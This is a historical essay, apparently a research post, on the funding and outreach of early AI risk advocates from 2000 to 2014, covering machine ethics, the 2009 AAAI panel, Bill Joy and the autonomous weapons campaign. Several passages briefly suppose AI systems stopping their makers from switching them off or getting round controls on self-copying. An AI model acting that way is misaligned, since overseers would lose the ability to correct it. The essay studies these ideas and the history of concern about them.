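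Academic critics later objected that the principles were too narrow. *Robots are not just tools* (2017), a commentary, argued that the group had too easily assumed it knew what future robots could be, but this criticism came too late to help anyone looking for money in 2010.

### *Moral Machines* and the Singularity Institute

The closest link between machine ethics and military robots was *Moral Machines* (2009), a book by Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and Colin Allen, a philosopher at Indiana University. Wallach and Allen also consulted on the Navy project, as they noted in a blog post, *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2009). Lin and colleagues drew much of their chapter on programming morality from *Moral Machines*.

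The argument Lin and colleagues took from it starts with a robot in a very limited setting, whose designers can foresee every situation and program the right response. They called this operational morality. It fails once robots become more autonomous, meet unforeseen situations, or grow too complex for engineers to predict. Such robots need functional morality, the ability to weigh moral considerations for themselves. Designers can try to supply it from the top down, by programming an ethical theory, or from the bottom up, by rewarding good behaviour as parents might with a child. Fixed rules fail in unexpected cases, and learning works best with one clear goal, which is rare on a battlefield, so Lin and colleagues preferred to combine the two approaches.

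The early advocates had begun from the same problem, that nobody can list every case in advance. If a hospital robot learns the wrong principle, its makers can switch it off and try again. But the advocates feared a machine that could stop its makers from doing this, so they wanted its goals to be right the first time.

Wallach and Allen seem to have regarded the long-term future of AI as partly their own subject. In *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), they remarked that no members of the machine ethics community had attended the panel on the future of AI that AAAI convened in 2009.

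The Singularity Institute knew the field and occasionally met its members. In 2004 it launched a website called *3 Laws Unsafe*, timed for the film *I, Robot*, to argue that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would not keep AI safe. The Navy's authors and the British group also rejected the laws, though for other reasons. Wallach spoke at the institute's 2007 Summit. Part of Arkin's Army-funded work, *Governing Lethal Behavior* (Arkin, 2008), appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, who co-edited the proceedings, was also the institute's director of research around that time.

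The institute's fullest early response to machine ethics was a 2009 conference paper by Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton. They argued that the field usually assumed that machines would be less capable than people and that designers would improve them step by step within a human society. They accepted these assumptions for the near future, but pointed out that they might not hold for machines at or above human level. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm went further, arguing that a superhuman machine would produce terrible results if it pursued any of the leading moral theories literally.

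So the institute treated machine ethics as useful but incomplete, and wrote for the field's conferences. No joint paper or grant proposal with the Andersons, Arkin or Lin has turned up.

### What an application would have needed

Yudkowsky could not have competed for Arkin's grant. In *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014), a talk to a defence industry audience, Arkin could point to 30 years in robotics and earlier funding from DARPA, the Army and the Navy.

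Lin's group is a fairer comparison. It was based at California Polytechnic State University, and Abney's highest degree was a master's. The group's technical reputation came from Bekey, who had founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California. According to Wallach and Allen's post on the Navy report, the group had earlier called itself the Nanoethics Group, so its members had moved from the ethics of nanotechnology, the subject of the 2003 law, to a subject the Navy would fund. To get this funding, they needed a university affiliation, one respected engineer and a topic close to the sponsor's plans.

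The institute could have found the first two through a partner, which NSF's rules sometimes required. Under NSF's *Ethics Education in Science and Engineering (EESE)* programme, only universities and professional associations could lead a bid, but other organisations could join and receive part of the money. NSF expected to spend $1.55 million on 5 to 12 awards in 2006. The programme funded ethics teaching for scientists and engineers, so it suited a course on the risks of advanced AI better than research on friendly AI.

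A better proposal would have followed the Andersons' approach. In 2006, for example, a computer scientist and a researcher from the institute might have asked for $100,000 to study whether a principle learned from easy cases still gives acceptable results in very different ones. They could have built a small program, tested it on medical dilemmas, and used the failures to explain why more capable machines would be harder to control. The proposal would have had some chance, because NSF had already accepted the Andersons' warning about unrestrained machine intelligence.

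FHI had an easier route because it was already part of Oxford University, and Paul Newman, an Oxford roboticist, took part in the British retreat. None of the 14 people who signed the principles came from FHI, and there is no sign that it asked to take part. Someone from FHI might at least have argued against calling robots "simply tools" before the group published.

Most of the paid work would still have been about present-day machines. The Andersons had to deliver prototypes in limited domains, and Arkin had to deliver a governor that followed the laws of war. An early advocate funded on similar terms might have spent a quarter of the time on superhuman AI. That fraction is a guess, but a sponsor in 2006 probably wouldn't have accepted three quarters.

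The sums were also small. Michael Anderson's two NSF grants totaled $186,874 over about a decade, less than Thiel reportedly gave the institute in a single year. One such grant could have supported a junior researcher such as Salamon for two or three years, before university overheads. It could not have replaced the institute's donors, but it would have given the advocates a public funder and colleagues in academic ethics when they had hardly any of either.

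### The military's money

The largest sum came at the end of the period, in 2014, when the Office of Naval Research offered $7.5 million to researchers at Tufts, Yale and other universities to explore robots that could reason about morality, as Naval Technology reported. This was more than twice what the whole AI safety field is thought to have spent in 2015. Paul Bello, the programme's director, said researchers were "playing catch-up" on the ethical and legal questions. Selmer Bringsjord, one of the researchers, explained in RPI's *Teaching Robots Right From Wrong* that no finite set of rules could anticipate every situation in war, a point the early advocates had been making about AI in general for a decade.

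But military money would also have drawn criticism. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, had warned that armed forces might use the ethicists they paid to justify going ahead with robot weapons. Lin and colleagues replied that outsiders could easily spot this by checking how much the military spent on ethics and whether it followed the advice. They conceded that by then it might be too late for the people harmed. In the press release from his Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, Lin commended the Navy's "foresight". Winner had warned Congress in 2003 about this friendliness toward sponsors.

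Arkin's governor was open to a similar complaint, because it might prevent some war crimes but also make governments more willing to let machines kill. In his own survey, 69% of respondents thought that robots would make wars easier to start. An advocate who took the Army's money would soon have had to explain that decision to the people campaigning to ban autonomous weapons.

AI ethics researchers, many of whom object to surveillance and military technology, would therefore probably not have considered the Pentagon a better patron than Thiel. (Thiel had such ties himself, having co-founded Palantir, which sells software to armies and intelligence agencies.) Warning the Army about advanced AI was also more likely than warning Congress to make the government want it sooner. NSF grants carried much less of this risk but offered much less money.

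## What academic AI researchers concluded in 2009

NSF could fund machine ethics without deciding whether machines would ever surpass their designers. In 2008 AAAI asked some of the best-known people in the field to consider that question. AAAI's president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell.

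AAAI asked the panel to review and respond to concerns about people losing control of intelligent machines, an agenda highly relevant to early AI risk advocates. The terms of reference mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and the singularity of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer.

### The panel and its members

AAAI lists 25 participants, including the chairs, and three subgroups. After months of email and phone calls, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The chairs liked the symbolism of the site, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of genetic engineering.

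None of the panel's 25 members was an early AI risk advocate, and there is no sign that the panel consulted one. At least one member, Sebastian Thrun, knew the Singularity Institute, since he had spoken at its first Summit. The panel also left out machine ethics researchers, so it probably didn't single out the advocates for exclusion.

Horvitz gave his reasons for the study in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He thought AI researchers would eventually have to make a statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and public worry about intelligent machines. He compared some technologists' ideas to the Rapture. So the leaders of academic AI had noticed the publicity about the singularity, but mainly saw it as something they needed to answer. The institute had helped make its own message less clear by putting Kurzweil on its board and having him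 speak at its events.

### The interim findings

In August 2009 the chairs published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). On the advocates' subject they reported the following:

- "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems
- a "shared sense" that more research "would be valuable" on understanding and verifying how complex computer systems behave, to reduce unexpected outcomes
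- a recommendation from "some panelists" for research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish different kinds
- a suggestion to tell people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and turn attention to shorter-term problems.

Verification means checking in advance that a system will stay within certain limits. For a lift, engineers can list every state of the doors and motor and confirm that the doors never open between floors. This is much harder for a program that learns, or that works in places its designers did not foresee.

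Defenders of the advocates can point out that the field's main society had considered loss of control, found it unlikely, and planned to reassure the public. Anyone who applied for a university post to study the danger after August 2009 would have had to explain why so many eminent people disagreed.

A critic can quote the panel's published call for research, which endorsed something close to the technical work the early advocates wanted on keeping powerful systems within limits. An applicant to NSF could have cited that endorsement without mentioning superhuman machines, but no such application has turned up.

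The panel's opinions, as recorded in the text, support the defenders, since doubts about an intelligence explosion were widespread and only some members wanted to study it. But the panel was willing to prepare for dangers that had not yet appeared. It recommended research on criminal uses of AI, such as malware that learns about its victims, although the chairs knew of no such case. Members could picture smarter malware because viruses already existed, and the advocates would have had to offer them an equally believable path to an intelligence explosion.

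The panel does not seem to have examined the advocates' best argument. Horvitz and Selman named Kurzweil as a source of utopian hopes and traced the fears to novels and films. They did not mention Bostrom or Yudkowsky, although Oxford University Press had published Yudkowsky's chapters the year before. They also did not discuss anything like Bostrom's paperclip machine.

The summary also understated a disagreement. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in a blog post, *The Singularity* (2009), that David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, had told him a singularity could happen in the next couple of decades and would definitely happen eventually. McAllester expected that people would first converse easily with computers, and that an "AI chain reaction", his term for an intelligence explosion, would follow. His forecast was close to that of the early advocates. Fortnow disagreed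 with it because he thought people reason in ways that computers never can.

### How the advocates responded

The panel's work was easy to find. On 15 July 2009, the chairs and six other members presented it in Pasadena at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), a leading meeting in the field, in a session listed as *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (IJCAI, 2009). The front-page story in The New York Times followed later that month. AAAI's web page for the study gave an address for comments.

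Even so, in May 2010 a LessWrong commenter quoted the sceptical passage, which they had found on another discussion site, and wondered how the community had missed it. The commenter could not find any justification from the panel for its position. The institute's staff may have read the report at once, even if this commenter had not. Robin Hanson, an economist well known to LessWrong readers, also posted a link to the panel at some point. But no reply to the report or comment to AAAI from anyone at the institute has surfaced.

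In a later LessWrong thread, someone trying to find out what mainstream researchers thought only vaguely remembered the report. One participant emailed McAllester to ask whether the panel had made progress on sharing its reasons with the public. McAllester answered that many people had supported the wording, but he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction in the next few decades. "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen," he added.

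His reply was hardly that of a safety campaigner, but it took only one email from a stranger to learn that the head of the relevant subgroup accepted the premise most of his colleagues doubted. The institute could have found this out in 2009 and asked him to help with the definitions that some panel members wanted.

The most systematic approach to AI researchers came from a volunteer, Alexander Kruel, who interviewed them from 2011 to 2013. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* on LessWrong includes the letter he sent them. He asked when they expected human-level AI, how likely it was to make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, and how likely it was to cause human extinction. He told them that he was not a journalist, had no academic position and was writing for a community blog.

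Some LessWrong users thought the letter looked like the work of a crank and might put researchers off, but Muehlhauser listed the interviews among the useful things volunteers could do. One commenter reported secondhand that the institute was quietly approaching influential research groups itself.

The answers were still useful because they could reveal misunderstandings. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, a respondent named Uther expected problems "less 'Terminator' and more 'Sorcerer's apprentice'", the story in which an enchanted broom fetches water as ordered and floods the house because the apprentice can't make it stop. Uther found such problems less worrying because the machine would not be trying to hurt anyone. But the early advocates' argument had never depended on malice. Uther had accepted half of it, that a machine could do harm without meaning to, and took that as reassurance.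 A conversation might have cleared up the misunderstanding.

The institute tried to reach academics through conference papers, but as far as the record shows, few of the people who led AI research read them. The advocates missed an unusually good opportunity, since 25 leading researchers had just spent months on the subject.

### An invitation that worked

The institute had more success with David Chalmers, one of the world's best-known philosophers of mind. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, said an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit spurred him to think further about the intelligence explosion. He thanked Shulman and Vassar for comments. He wrote that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had mostly ignored the idea, perhaps because it sounded so speculative. He named a few exceptions, including Bostrom's institute and two symposia that Hofstadter organised in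 1999 and 2000.

Chalmers wanted to state the argument precisely enough that a sceptic would have to say which step was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI within centuries. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to build something that does what it does.
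2. Once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades, because people can usually extend a method that works.
3. Once there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades, for the reason Good gave in 1965.
4. So there will be AI++, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops it.

This did not require accepting Kurzweil's timetable. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

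The third step is the weakest. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that each improvement might be smaller than the last. If gains keep halving, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, they never add up to more than 20. Chalmers replied that he had specified a minimum size for every gain, which answers the logical objection. A critic can still ask why the gains should stay that large. Thorstad later argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions lack support.

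The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about four as endorsing the singularity, eleven as sympathetic, three as mildly sceptical and seven as wholly sceptical. He identified eight of the commentators as AI researchers and classified six of them as supportive or sympathetic.

This result was very different from the AAAI panel's, but the commentators were not a representative sample. Two of the six, Goertzel and Kurzweil, had held positions at the institute, and people who consider a subject silly tend not to write about it. Bringsjord, who later worked on the Navy's project on moral robots, was among the wholehearted sceptics, so the academics closest to public funding were not necessarily the most receptive.

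Some sceptics said other dangers deserved the attention. Chalmers answered that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. That was a modest number, but the early advocates had far fewer.

Chalmers had been interested in the idea since his student days, and first saw the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. The Summit gave him, by then a distinguished academic, a reason to write down what he already half believed, and the journal published it. Gaining him as an ally took few resources, though he brought attention rather than funding.

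Academic publishers were also willing to print the debate. In 2012 Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, an essay collection that reprinted Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. Three years after its interim report, the panel had still not issued a final one. In a response in the book, Itamar Arel wrote that the report reflected researchers' frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He thought one might come fairly soon, cited deep learning as one promising approach, and warned that dismissing human-level AI might be a historic mistake.

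### How researchers received the subject in 2013 and 2014

In August 2013 Stuart Russell chaired a panel at IJCAI in Beijing called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?" Thrun, Sandberg from FHI and Henry Kautz, a recent AAAI president, took part. So did Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote the British robotics principles and describes the session in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013).

The organisers had worried about attendance because it was Friday afternoon and the contributed talks were over, but the hall was full, with more people than at many of the main lectures. The panel argued about whether humanity ever really faces threats to its existence, and Thrun was extremely optimistic. Russell wanted AI researchers to organise themselves as biologists had over biological weapons, and to do better than physicists had with nuclear weapons. The turnout showed curiosity rather than agreement, but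 an FHI researcher could now discuss the subject on equal terms with the field's leaders.

Members of the 2009 panel had not changed their views much. Tom Mitchell, who led machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, had told The New York Times that the Asilomar meeting made him want to speak out more, especially about the collection of personal data. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he still considered privacy and computer viruses more serious than advanced AI. He did not expect advanced AI to be a significant danger for 20 to 40 years, but he believed it deserved at least a little thought.

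Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University said the panel was interesting but produced few concrete results. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*, he saw no evidence that a chain reaction of self-improvement was likely. A DARPA-funded learning system he had worked on filled its disks after about a week. But he said grants would probably interest more academics in safety, and he would be happy to see a foundation pay for meetings on it, which he thought AAAI would be excellent at organising. He also said funding agencies cared less about safety than about making AI more capable.

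Dietterich's remarks cast doubt on the idea that academics had to become worried before they would do the work. Some would have done it for a grant, as researchers do in most fields. The advocates could have tried offering a few small grants with Thiel's or Tallinn's money. They would still have depended on technologists, but they would have gained academic colleagues.

Horvitz took the panel's questions to Stanford University, which accepted his proposal for a hundred-year study of AI in June 2014. One of the 18 topics he listed for it was the loss of control of AI systems. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) wrote that anxieties about this needed attention "even if they are unwarranted", and that premature fear might halt valuable research. He seems to have wanted both to study the danger and to calm people, much as he had in 2009.

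### Would better outreach have changed minds sooner?

About five years after the panel, in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides for a talk, Selman recalled that members had favoured careful study but had seen no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI and struck them as "too alarmist". He wrote that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, and he thought technical progress was the reason.

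Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had finally begun to work. For decades, researchers had built programs that could plan and reason, assuming that something else would supply a description of the world. Thrun's car Stanley, for example, drove practically "blind" in 2005. Once deep learning let machines see and hear, researchers could connect those older programs to the real world, and autonomous systems no longer seemed so distant. He admitted that the field had not predicted this and that many researchers had given up on neural networks.

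By then he was also proposing separate AI modules to monitor a running system. Though he was a chair of the sceptical panel, he had adopted the early advocates' vocabulary through a professor, Russell, whom he credited with the phrase "Friendly AI by design".

Russell's experience supports Selman. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most his colleagues had no interest in the long-term effects of major advances in AI. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) records this and his view that the case for delay had been stronger five or ten years earlier. If a leading professor could not interest the field before the technology improved, Yudkowsky was not going to win over most of the AAAI panel in 2009.

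But progress alone did not persuade people. Most of Krueger's colleagues at Montreal were contributing to it and still hadn't considered where it might lead. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he argues that researchers engaged with the danger only because the publicity around *Superintelligence* made them feel they had to defend themselves. Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, initially attributed the concern to people reading too much science fiction. Their argument on the laboratory's mailing list ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. He later became a prominent advocate of work on the risk.

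Earlier outreach could probably have won a few allies, such as McAllester, without changing the majority's opinion. A few might have been enough, since Lin's group had won Navy money with one respected engineer. It would have been harder to tell a prospective ally what there was to work on. Russell told GiveWell that the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework, and that money from NSF or DARPA was "conceivable but unlikely" until somebody had developed one. This is good evidence for the weak form of the common defence, because Russell was sympathetic and knew the funders.

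He also suggested how to get a framework. About a dozen researchers would go on a retreat for a week or two, then spend a few years publishing the results, after which the government might pay for a full programme. At $300 a day and $1,000 for travel per person, two weeks for twelve people would have cost about $62,000. The Singularity Institute had spent more than that on its 2007 Summit, so it could have afforded the retreat. But it lacked a host whose invitation leading researchers would accept, and there is no sign that it asked McAllester, Thrun or anyone else on the panel to host.

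## Public alarm and the campaign against autonomous weapons

The AAAI panel thought loss of control unlikely, but by then many magazine readers had met the idea and taken it seriously. In April 2000, the year Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, *Wired* ran Bill Joy's cover essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make people an endangered species. Critics could not easily accuse him of not understanding technology, because he was a founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and had co-chaired a committee that advised President Clinton on computing.

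### What Joy proposed

Joy worried most about things that copy themselves. A nuclear bomb requires rare materials and a large facility, and it explodes once, but a new germ or a self-copying machine might take only knowledge and a small laboratory, and it could keep spreading after one release. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper profile, applied this to AI, explaining that once an intelligent robot exists, it is a small step to a robot species that makes improved copies of itself. This is close to what the early advocates feared, but it was only a third of Joy's subject. It did get attention, and The Register reported in March 2000 that sensationalists had pounced on Joy's quotation from Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about human control of machines.

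His remedy was "relinquishment", an agreement not to pursue certain kinds of knowledge. He suggested inspections like those for weapons treaties, and an oath for scientists. His model was the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have discussed arms control since 1957. He thought Pugwash had started about 15 years too late and wanted this discussion to begin sooner.

Joy worked hard to spread the message. Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, mentioned forums at the Aspen Institute and an interview on CNN. By October, Joy was giving a talk or writing an article at least once a week.

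Kurzweil (2000), whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, gave the most constructive reply in *Promise and Peril*. He agreed that the dangers were real and often defended Joy against people who called them impossible. But he thought that giving up a whole field would drive it underground, to the people least likely to be careful. He preferred "fine-grained" limits. In one proposed design, a tiny machine would have to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so the server's owner could stop the copying by refusing to send them. This might work for a simple machine, but the early advocates were worried about machines clever enough to get the instructions anyway.

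John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the researcher Paul Duguid thought Joy had overlooked how people shape technology. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, recalled that forecasters in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear reactor in every home. Protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and treaties had drastically slowed nuclear power, and consumer boycotts were doing something similar to genetically modified food. They doubted that robots would threaten society before the machines could "survive a committee meeting" or join a union, and they thought machines could not learn in any significant way. Their argument about society has held up better than their claim about learning, but it depends on somebody organising the protests and drafting the treaties. Brown and Duguid complained that Joy had sounded the alarm with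 little thought about how to respond to it.

### The readers who agreed with him

In July 2000, *Wired* printed about ten pages of responses to Joy's essay from 85 readers. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a message to a mailing list for extropians, who wanted technology to remove human limits as fast as possible, reported that most were favourable. The writer was disappointed, having expected the readers to "rake Joy over the coals as we have done here". Another list member, quoted in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!* (2000), had called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and found it a little sad to see in the heart of Silicon Valley.

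Magazine letters are a poor sample of the public, since editors choose them and people without an opinion don't write. Still, these came from readers of a magazine that had spent years celebrating the digital age, and they went against what its most enthusiastic followers expected. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in the extropian list in those years, so the early advocates came out of the community that was attacking Joy. A reader who was frightened by the essay and looked for an organisation to support would have found an institute in Atlanta that wanted to speed up AI.

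Joy's critics on the right thought his allies were on the left. *Joy, to the World*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, called his essay a "childish manifesto". George Gilder and Richard Vigilante attacked it in *The American Spectator* in March 2001. The Foresight Institute's *issues raised by bill joy still being debated* reproduced the blurb for their article, which read in part "The Left is OverJoyed".

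This had some merit. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns for limits on the genetic modification of people, was among the groups still recommending Joy's essay ten years later. Reynolds (2010) noted on the center's blog, in *The futures that don't need us, that didn't happen*, that the essay was the only cautious item on the reading list for that year's Singularity Summit. The center could have offered readers and political contacts from outside the computer industry, and the advocates could have allied with it without dropping AI risk. But an alliance would have been awkward for Bostrom, who had just co-edited a book on human enhancement, and for an institute with many transhumanist donors.

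### From readers to members

Michael Crichton's *Prey* (2002) reached far more people than Joy did. In the novel, a company builds a swarm of tiny flying cameras, controls them with software modelled on predators, and loses them in the desert, where they learn and breed. Most of what goes wrong is in the software, though readers remember the book as being about nanotechnology. No bestseller of those years came much closer to the early advocates' worry about learning machines with badly chosen goals.

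It seems to have frightened few people for long. *Public Perceptions about Nanotechnology* (Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie, 2004) reported a survey of Americans taken about a year and a half later. Most had heard little or nothing about the technology, and they felt more hopeful than worried. The European Commission's Eurobarometer asked about robots in 2012, the political scientist Charli Carpenter commissioned a poll on robot weapons in 2013, and the Pew Research Center asked about future technologies in February 2014. The questions below are paraphrased.

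| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb and Macoubrie, 2004 | 1,536 US adults | Which risk of nanotechnology is it most important to avoid? | Most common answer: losing privacy to tiny surveillance devices |
| Eurobarometer, 2012 | Almost 27,000 people in 27 EU countries | Do robots require careful management? | 91% agreed |
| Carpenter, 2013 | 1,000 US adults | Do you favour or oppose completely autonomous robotic weapons in war? | 55% opposed |
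| Pew, 2014 | 1,001 US adults | Would lifelike robots as the main carers for the old and sick be a change for the better or worse? | 65% said worse |

None of these is a measure of concern about AI risk, since someone who wants careful management of robots may be thinking of factory accidents. We found no national poll from before 2014 that asked whether machines might become more capable than people and escape their control. Without such a poll, it is harder for anyone, including the advocates, to claim to know that the public did not care. A single question on a shared national survey costs roughly a thousand dollars, so the Singularity Institute could have asked one in any year after 2006.

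People can also take an interest in a danger without giving money to reduce it. Suppose a million people read a novel about runaway machines, one in a thousand then joins a society, and each member pays $50 a year. The society gets $50,000 a year, enough to pay Salamon's 2011 salary and some printing bills. The rate is a guess, and recruiting members costs money, but on these numbers a bestseller could support a small office and not much more. Readers also need an organization to send the money to. Eric Drexler's readers had one because he co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1986, the year he published the book that made nanotechnology famous. That membership group got Peterson the chance to testify before Congress in 2003.

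Joy gave his readers no movement to join. In *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Walker asked him in 2000 whether he could see a political movement capable of constraining technology. He replied, "That would be very rational", but added that society lacked the institutions and would have to develop new ones. He does not seem to have tried to build such a movement. Its demands would have been difficult to write, because relinquishment covered three industries at very different stages and Joy had not decided which research should stop.

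Joy put his effort into pandemics instead. By the time Huang (2006) interviewed him for *New Scientist* in *How much do we need to know?*, his venture capital firm had announced $200 million for biodefence, about sixty times what the whole AI safety field is thought to have spent in 2015. He wanted insurers to put a price on dangerous research, and no longer believed that people would become extinct this century. The firm's money was never likely to go to AI risk, because a venture fund can sell vaccines and diagnostic tests, but nobody was buying friendly AI. It wouldn't have been an alternative to funding from technologists anyway, because Joy was a technologist who had made his fortune in computing.

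### Why the early advocates avoided mass outreach

Yudkowsky explained his view of popular movements in one of his chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He sorted responses to AI risk by how many people would have to cooperate:

- *Nearly everyone.* A worldwide agreement to stop AI research is an example. He thought such plans unworkable, because a few defectors could ruin them.
- *A majority*, for instance of one country's voters. He accepted that this sometimes works, but only after decades of effort and with some luck. He warned that history books are misleading here, because they describe the movements that won and leave out the far more numerous ones that came to nothing.
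- *A small group* with enough talent and money to finish a particular job. The institute's own plan to build a friendly AI belonged here.

This is a better argument than simple disdain for the public, and the warning about history books is correct. But it relies on comparing a movement that would probably fail with a small group that is assumed to succeed at a task nobody knew how to do. By 2012 Karnofsky put the chance that such a project would end terribly above 90%, while a failed movement would at least not have built anything.

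In a 2011 paper on information hazards, Bostrom described "attention hazards", cases in which drawing attention to a powerful idea increases the danger even if the idea is already public. He was writing about dangerous knowledge in general, but the same reasoning suggests that telling the world how powerful AI could be might start a race to build it. Transformer attributes this reasoning to the AI safety field as a whole and says it "wasn't paranoid", because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

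However, the example supports the opposite conclusion, because the people who founded OpenAI were technologists and investors, the audience the early advocates had been cultivating since 2005. A schoolteacher who read *Superintelligence* could not start an AI company. If attention was dangerous, it was most dangerous at the Summits, where DeepMind's founders met Thiel.

The advocates could also reach the public when they wanted to. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing a Harry Potter story about rational thinking, which gained a very large readership online. He used it to interest people in reasoning and to draw some of them to LessWrong. In 2012 and 2013 the institute gave up most of its outreach to concentrate on research.

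### The campaign that did form

During the same period, another small group of academics took a related subject to the United Nations. In September 2009 Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who had warned about military money, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. They wanted governments to discuss limits on armed robots, including a ban on robots that attack without a human decision. For its first three years, the committee was mainly a group of professors who held workshops.

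Then Human Rights Watch took up the cause, and things moved quickly:

- November 2012: Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic publish *Losing Humanity*, which calls for a ban on weapons that could choose and attack targets without human intervention. Two days later the US Defense Department issues its first policy on autonomous weapons.
- April 2013: a coalition of charities launches the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London.
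- May 2013: Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killing, asks governments to halt work on such weapons while they discuss the matter.
- November 2013: the countries that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agree to hold talks.
- May 2014: the talks take place in Geneva over four days. Sharkey and Arkin argue opposite sides.

The meeting came eighteen months after the report. Unlike Joy, the coalition had organisers who had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster bombs, so they knew the diplomats and the procedure. They had one short demand and could ask for a place on the agenda of an existing forum. They could also cite a precedent, because the same convention had banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had used them widely. *Losing Humanity* also examined Arkin's ethical governor and found it inadequate, so the campaigners had an answer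 for anyone who said that engineers would solve the problem.

At first they won only a hearing. Just five governments in Geneva supported a ban, and none was a leading maker of military robots.

No budget for the campaign's first two years has been found, so its funding has to be inferred from that of its members. Human Rights Watch takes no money from governments. In 2010 the financier George Soros, who also gave to Oxford's matched fund for research on the future, promised it $100 million over ten years. IKV Pax Christi, a Dutch peace group on the steering committee, received grants from its own government. Most members of Sharkey's committee were academics already paid by their universities. Funders outside the computer industry were therefore paying people to work on human control of machines while FHI was searching for such funding. But they were paying for arms control, and none of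 them is known to have considered superhuman AI.

### Could the early advocates have joined?

AI risk advocates could have reached the campaigners easily. Pugwash, which Joy had held up as a model, sat on the campaign's steering committee. The physicist Mark Gubrud, a member of Sharkey's committee, had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, years before it became the common name for what DeepMind was trying to build. Other charities could join the coalition if they backed its demand, and about fifty had done so by 2014. Individuals could help without paying, and in October 2013 Sharkey's committee released a call for a ban signed by more than 270 scientists and engineers. There is no sign that either the Singularity Institute or FHI joined the coalition as an organisation.

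The main obstacle was a disagreement about why machines were dangerous. In 2009 Sharkey told *New Scientist* that he no longer believed in artificial intelligence and considered it a dangerous myth. He feared that armies would put too much trust in stupid robots, while the advocates feared clever ones. The campaign was already calling for people to keep meaningful control over decisions to kill, and both sides could have signed a statement saying so, though for different reasons.

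Both the advocates and the campaigners would have had to give something up. The advocates would have had to keep superintelligence out of joint statements and spend staff time on a weapon that most of them considered a minor part of the problem. An organisation that joined could hardly have applied for the military money that paid for Arkin's work, and might have annoyed AI researchers who depended on DARPA grants. The campaigners would have risked their credibility. Diplomats had agreed to talk about weapons that engineers might build within twenty or thirty years, and the convention works by consensus, so a partner known for predicting human extinction would have given a hostile government a good pretext to block progress.

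These costs look bearable, mostly because a coalition partner can save its own subject for its own publications. In July 2015, for example, FLI released an open letter against autonomous weapons that left out superintelligence, and thousands of AI researchers signed it. FLI had Tallinn as a co-founder and still worked with arms control advocates, so technologists' money did not rule out such an alliance. The Singularity Institute or FHI could have done something similar in 2013, though on a smaller scale, because neither could then have gathered as many signatures from the field.

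The campaign would have been useless to early AI risk advocates as a source of money, but it could offer them an audience of diplomats and journalists, and colleagues in human rights and peace groups who had no connection with Thiel.

### The same argument in 2025 and 2026

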